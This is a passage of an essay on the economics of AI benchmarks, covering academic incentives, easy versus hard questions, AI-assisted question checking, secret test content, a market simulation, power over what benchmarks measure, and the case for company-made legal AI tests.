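The model does not easily explain why academics make free tests. A university group that gives its benchmark away earns no money from it, so α should be close to zero. But the group does get a paper, citations and a reputation, which the model leaves out.

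These rewards come mostly from a benchmark's first version. In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), a Stanford-led analysis of how to test AI for lawyers, Guha, Zhang and colleagues likewise find that testing newer systems on an existing benchmark gives academics little to publish.

In the earlier example, citations might raise an academic's share to 0.5 for the first version of a test and leave it at 0.1 for maintenance afterwards. The academic would then invest 25 in making the test and 1 in each round of maintenance, even if society valued both stages equally. This matches the SWE-bench team's choice to build new benchmarks instead of refreshing the original.

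Guha and colleagues add that publication rules typically require academics to put the whole benchmark online. The questions can then end up in models' training data, so publishing the paper that earns an academic credit for a test also shortens the test's useful life.

The model also leaves out other private benefits. OpenAI paid to correct tests that understated its models' abilities, although every competitor benefited too. A developer with billions in revenue may find such a correction worthwhile even if it receives a tiny share of the total value. But it will pay for the corrections it cares about, which may not be the ones the public needs most.

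### Questions that are easy for people

Esposito and Zhang claim that useful questions must be about as difficult as the best models can handle, and that only rare experts can write them. The first claim is hard to dispute, but visual puzzles that are easy for people are a counterexample to the second.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved nine (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved none of the problems in 11 of the 17 categories. Many of the problems are therefore still too hard to rank the models well, even though almost anyone could check the answers.

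Even when models get easy questions right, a benchmark maker can separate them by scoring more strictly. Suppose one model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and another 99%, and each attempt is independent. If a model earns the point only by being right five times in a row, the first will score about 86% (0.97⁵) and the second about 95%. The gap grows from two points to nine, and the maker doesn't have to find rarer experts to write harder questions.

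Easy questions can also be better value. By the p(1 − p) rule, a question that models get right 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as an ideal one. If the easy question costs $10 and the ideal one $200, the same money buys 20 easy questions and nearly four times as much information. This holds only if both kinds measure the same ability. A model's skill at counting loops is a poor guide to its skill at chemistry, so a regulator worried about chemical weapons will still need chemists.

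Easy questions can also show where a model stops being reliable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up existing tests, including six in mathematics that range from single sums to high-school problems. It then looked for the hardest test on which each model scored 100%. This requires a perfect answer key. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. These questions are cheap to write, but they need better checking than most of the expensive tests in the table received.

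Choosing questions because models fail them can also bias a benchmark against those models. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two equally good models that each solve half of all tasks. If a benchmark maker keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second zero. Humanity's Last Exam used a milder version of this filter.

### Can AI write and check the questions?

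The argument based on a scarcity of experts would be even weaker if AI could do their work. The most encouraging evidence comes from Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, in which AI helped check the questions, some of the hardest in any benchmark, and find mistakes that specialists had missed.

Having experts examine only the questions that AI flags could cut costs considerably. If AI flags a third of 1,000 questions, experts have about 333 to read. This works only if the AI misses few errors, which experts can best test by checking a random sample of the questions it passed. People also made the final decisions at Epoch AI, so its review is evidence that AI makes experts more productive, but not that it can replace them.

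There is less evidence that AI can write good questions for testing the leading models. Simpler programs can already produce some kinds of questions. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that generate new questions and answers from templates, so that no model gets the same question twice. This works when a problem is easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can draw ten tangled loops and record ten as the answer, however hard the loops are for a model to count.

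A question about an unusual medical case is different, because the writer must know the right answer. If a model knows the answer, models of similar ability will probably know it too, so the question won't be hard enough. A stronger model could write questions for weaker ones, but the strongest models are the ones people most want to test. A model that checks its own questions may also repeat its own mistakes, and related models that make the same mistakes would be marked correct.

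### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark makers keep a test's content secret and publish its design, so that good questions last longer. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The SAT is an American university entrance exam run by the College Board, which keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the exam is useful without seeing upcoming questions. AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer can store the questions, while a student forgets most of them.

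Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. In one model they cite, by Ederer and colleagues (2018), an employer tells workers that one of two tasks will count for more but not which one, so the workers put effort into both. A developer that doesn't know how a benchmark weights coding and writing has a similar reason to improve at both. In theory, the case for this kind of secrecy is strongest when test-takers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the tester does.

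Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion. In their model, publishing questions makes a test less valid by increasing contamination, while publishing procedures makes the tester more accountable. But they assume both effects, and they leave out the main benefit of letting outsiders see the questions and find mistakes in them. FutureHouse, for example, could review the questions in Humanity's Last Exam because they were public.

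Wohnig and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the maker would replace a fixed share of the secret questions in each round of testing and could publish the old ones. Before the test, the maker would publish a digital fingerprint of each question and answer, so that it couldn't quietly change them later. If it retired 100 of 500 questions at random and outsiders found errors in ten, they could estimate that about 10% of the rest also had errors, give or take 6 percentage points.

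The maker would then need 100 new questions for every round. At the $300 to $1,000 per problem that Epoch AI advertised, each round would cost $30,000 to $100,000, not including the cost of checking the questions. Replacing questions every round deals with both contamination and hidden errors, but it makes the benchmark a permanent expense, the kind academics find hardest to cover.

### A simulation of secret tests

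Dave and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore how secret questions might affect the whole market. Three of the four authors also worked on the proposal by Truong and colleagues, so the simulation isn't an independent test of that proposal. It runs for 40 months and includes six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, funders and the media. Each month, the developers decide how to divide their spending between research, safety and their products, and up to 13 benchmarks score the results. Language models make the main decisions in one version, and fixed rules determine them in the other.

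For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most closely matched what the benchmark tested. When language models made the decisions, switching from public to secret benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the three that tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. When fixed rules made the decisions, the switch narrowed the gap on nine.

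The gap could widen because the simulated secret tests weighted the underlying abilities slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. A model that scores 50% on knowledge and 70% on reasoning gets 57% overall. If the secret version weights the two equally, the model gets 60%, although it is no better and doctors are no happier with it. In the simulation, developers had become strong at reasoning because the other benchmarks rewarded it, so shifting weight from knowledge to reasoning raised their scores.

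When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how results were reported, the pattern disappeared. The gap on each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in scoring explained at least 93% of the effect, so developers' reactions to secrecy hardly mattered.

The simulation has no questions for a model to memorise, so Dave and colleagues represent contamination, along with several other differences between public and secret tests, through the change in weights. The simulation is therefore more informative about secret tests that measure something slightly different than about secrecy itself. The results also depend on which benchmarks and consumers they included. When they counted only consumers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. Dave and colleagues present the simulation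 as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

It does suggest a useful addition to the public design. A maker with secret questions could publish how many of them test each skill, and show that models score similarly on the secret questions and a public sample when they have had access to neither. Users could then see whether the secret test still measured the skills it was named for.

### Power over what counts as progress

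A well-funded test with correct answers and secret questions can still measure the wrong thing. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the power to decide what a popular benchmark measures is a problem in itself. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described how ordinary practices can harm some groups even if nobody intends it.

When a benchmark becomes a standard, researchers work to raise scores on it because that is how they get noticed. Small laboratories contribute many of the improvements, but large companies are best placed to turn them into products. A researcher who thinks the benchmark measures the wrong thing can ignore it, but doing so hurts their career. Branford and Kraft call this an avoidable injustice because the most influential companies could change the system but haven't.

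Their most concrete example is that most popular tests of language models are in English, so developers have little reason to pay for data in other languages. On a hypothetical test with 95% of its questions in English and 1% in Swahili, raising a model's Swahili accuracy from 40% to 80% would add 0.4 points to its overall score, while raising its English accuracy by one point would add 0.95.

Esposito and Zhang describe a similar danger in economic terms. The more a score affects sales or regulation, the more a company gains from influencing which questions the test includes. Changing the mix of questions can change which model wins, even if every question is fair and the answer key is correct. Suppose model A solves 80% of coding questions and 40% of legal ones, while model B solves 60% and 64%. On a test with 50 questions of each kind, B wins by 62% to 60%. With 60 coding questions and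 40 legal ones, A wins by 64% to about 62%.

Branford and Kraft argue that although anyone can publish a benchmark, hardly anyone can get others to adopt it. The figures on how few benchmarks become popular support them. Their argument also applies to universities, since a handful of elite institutions made many of the most influential academic tests. Replacing company money with public money would not by itself produce more tests in Swahili.

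But they go too far in claiming that many highly visible benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. The Remote Labor Index, for example, shows how quickly AI agents are improving at real freelance projects, which is useful for freelancers to know, whatever its makers' motives.

Branford and Kraft want the people affected by AI to help choose what it is tested on, with regulators providing the venues. They also prefer local tests for particular uses to general rankings. That would make tests more relevant to the people who use them, but it would also require many more tests, each with fewer users to share the cost.

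### The case for company-made tests

Companies have three advantages as benchmark makers: money, speed and knowledge of how people use AI. OpenAI could pay 93 programmers to check SWE-bench, and Cognition released three versions of FrontierCode in under five months. A company with millions of customers also sees what they ask for and where its product fails, while academics often have to guess.

Guha and colleagues compare four groups that could test AI for lawyers. Some of their points are specific to law, where many AI tools are available only to law firms, but most apply more widely:

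| Group | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell AI tools | Money and technical skill | They gain from choosing tasks that flatter their products |
| Law firms and other buyers | Real documents and knowledge of daily use | They gain from hiding the results from rivals |
| Academics | Rigorous methods, willingness to report failures | Little money, usage data or access |
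| Public bodies | A duty to serve the whole public | Little technical capacity |

They think the buyers have the best usage data. Confidentiality rules can prevent a company that sells AI tools from seeing how its clients use them, so it may have to guess too. Developers of general chatbots usually see more, but their data is also incomplete, because people stop asking for things that a chatbot does badly. A test built only from customers' requests would leave out many of the tasks on which models most need to improve.

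One example in the paper shows why outside tests are still necessary. Thomson Reuters had advertised an AI legal research tool as avoiding made-up answers. Academics tested it and found that it made things up on 33% of their questions. The company then released its own error rate of 10% for the first time. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but only the academics had published theirs.

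Another company, Paxton AI, announced that its tool had scored over 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to tell whether one court case had explicitly overruled another, which very simple programs can do almost perfectly by checking only which words appear. The score was accurate, but lawyers could learn very little from it about whether to trust the tool.

Guha and colleagues suggest that the groups could share the work. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would set the methods, buyers would provide money and legal expertise, and developers would give technical help. They point to MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware that academics and large companies started together in 2018. In law, they expect that firms would join only if the tests covered their own work, and that members might want to see the results first. Their paper analyses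 conflicts of interest, and Guha discloses past consulting for the legal AI company Casetext and for Snorkel AI, the data supplier that supports Terminal-Bench.
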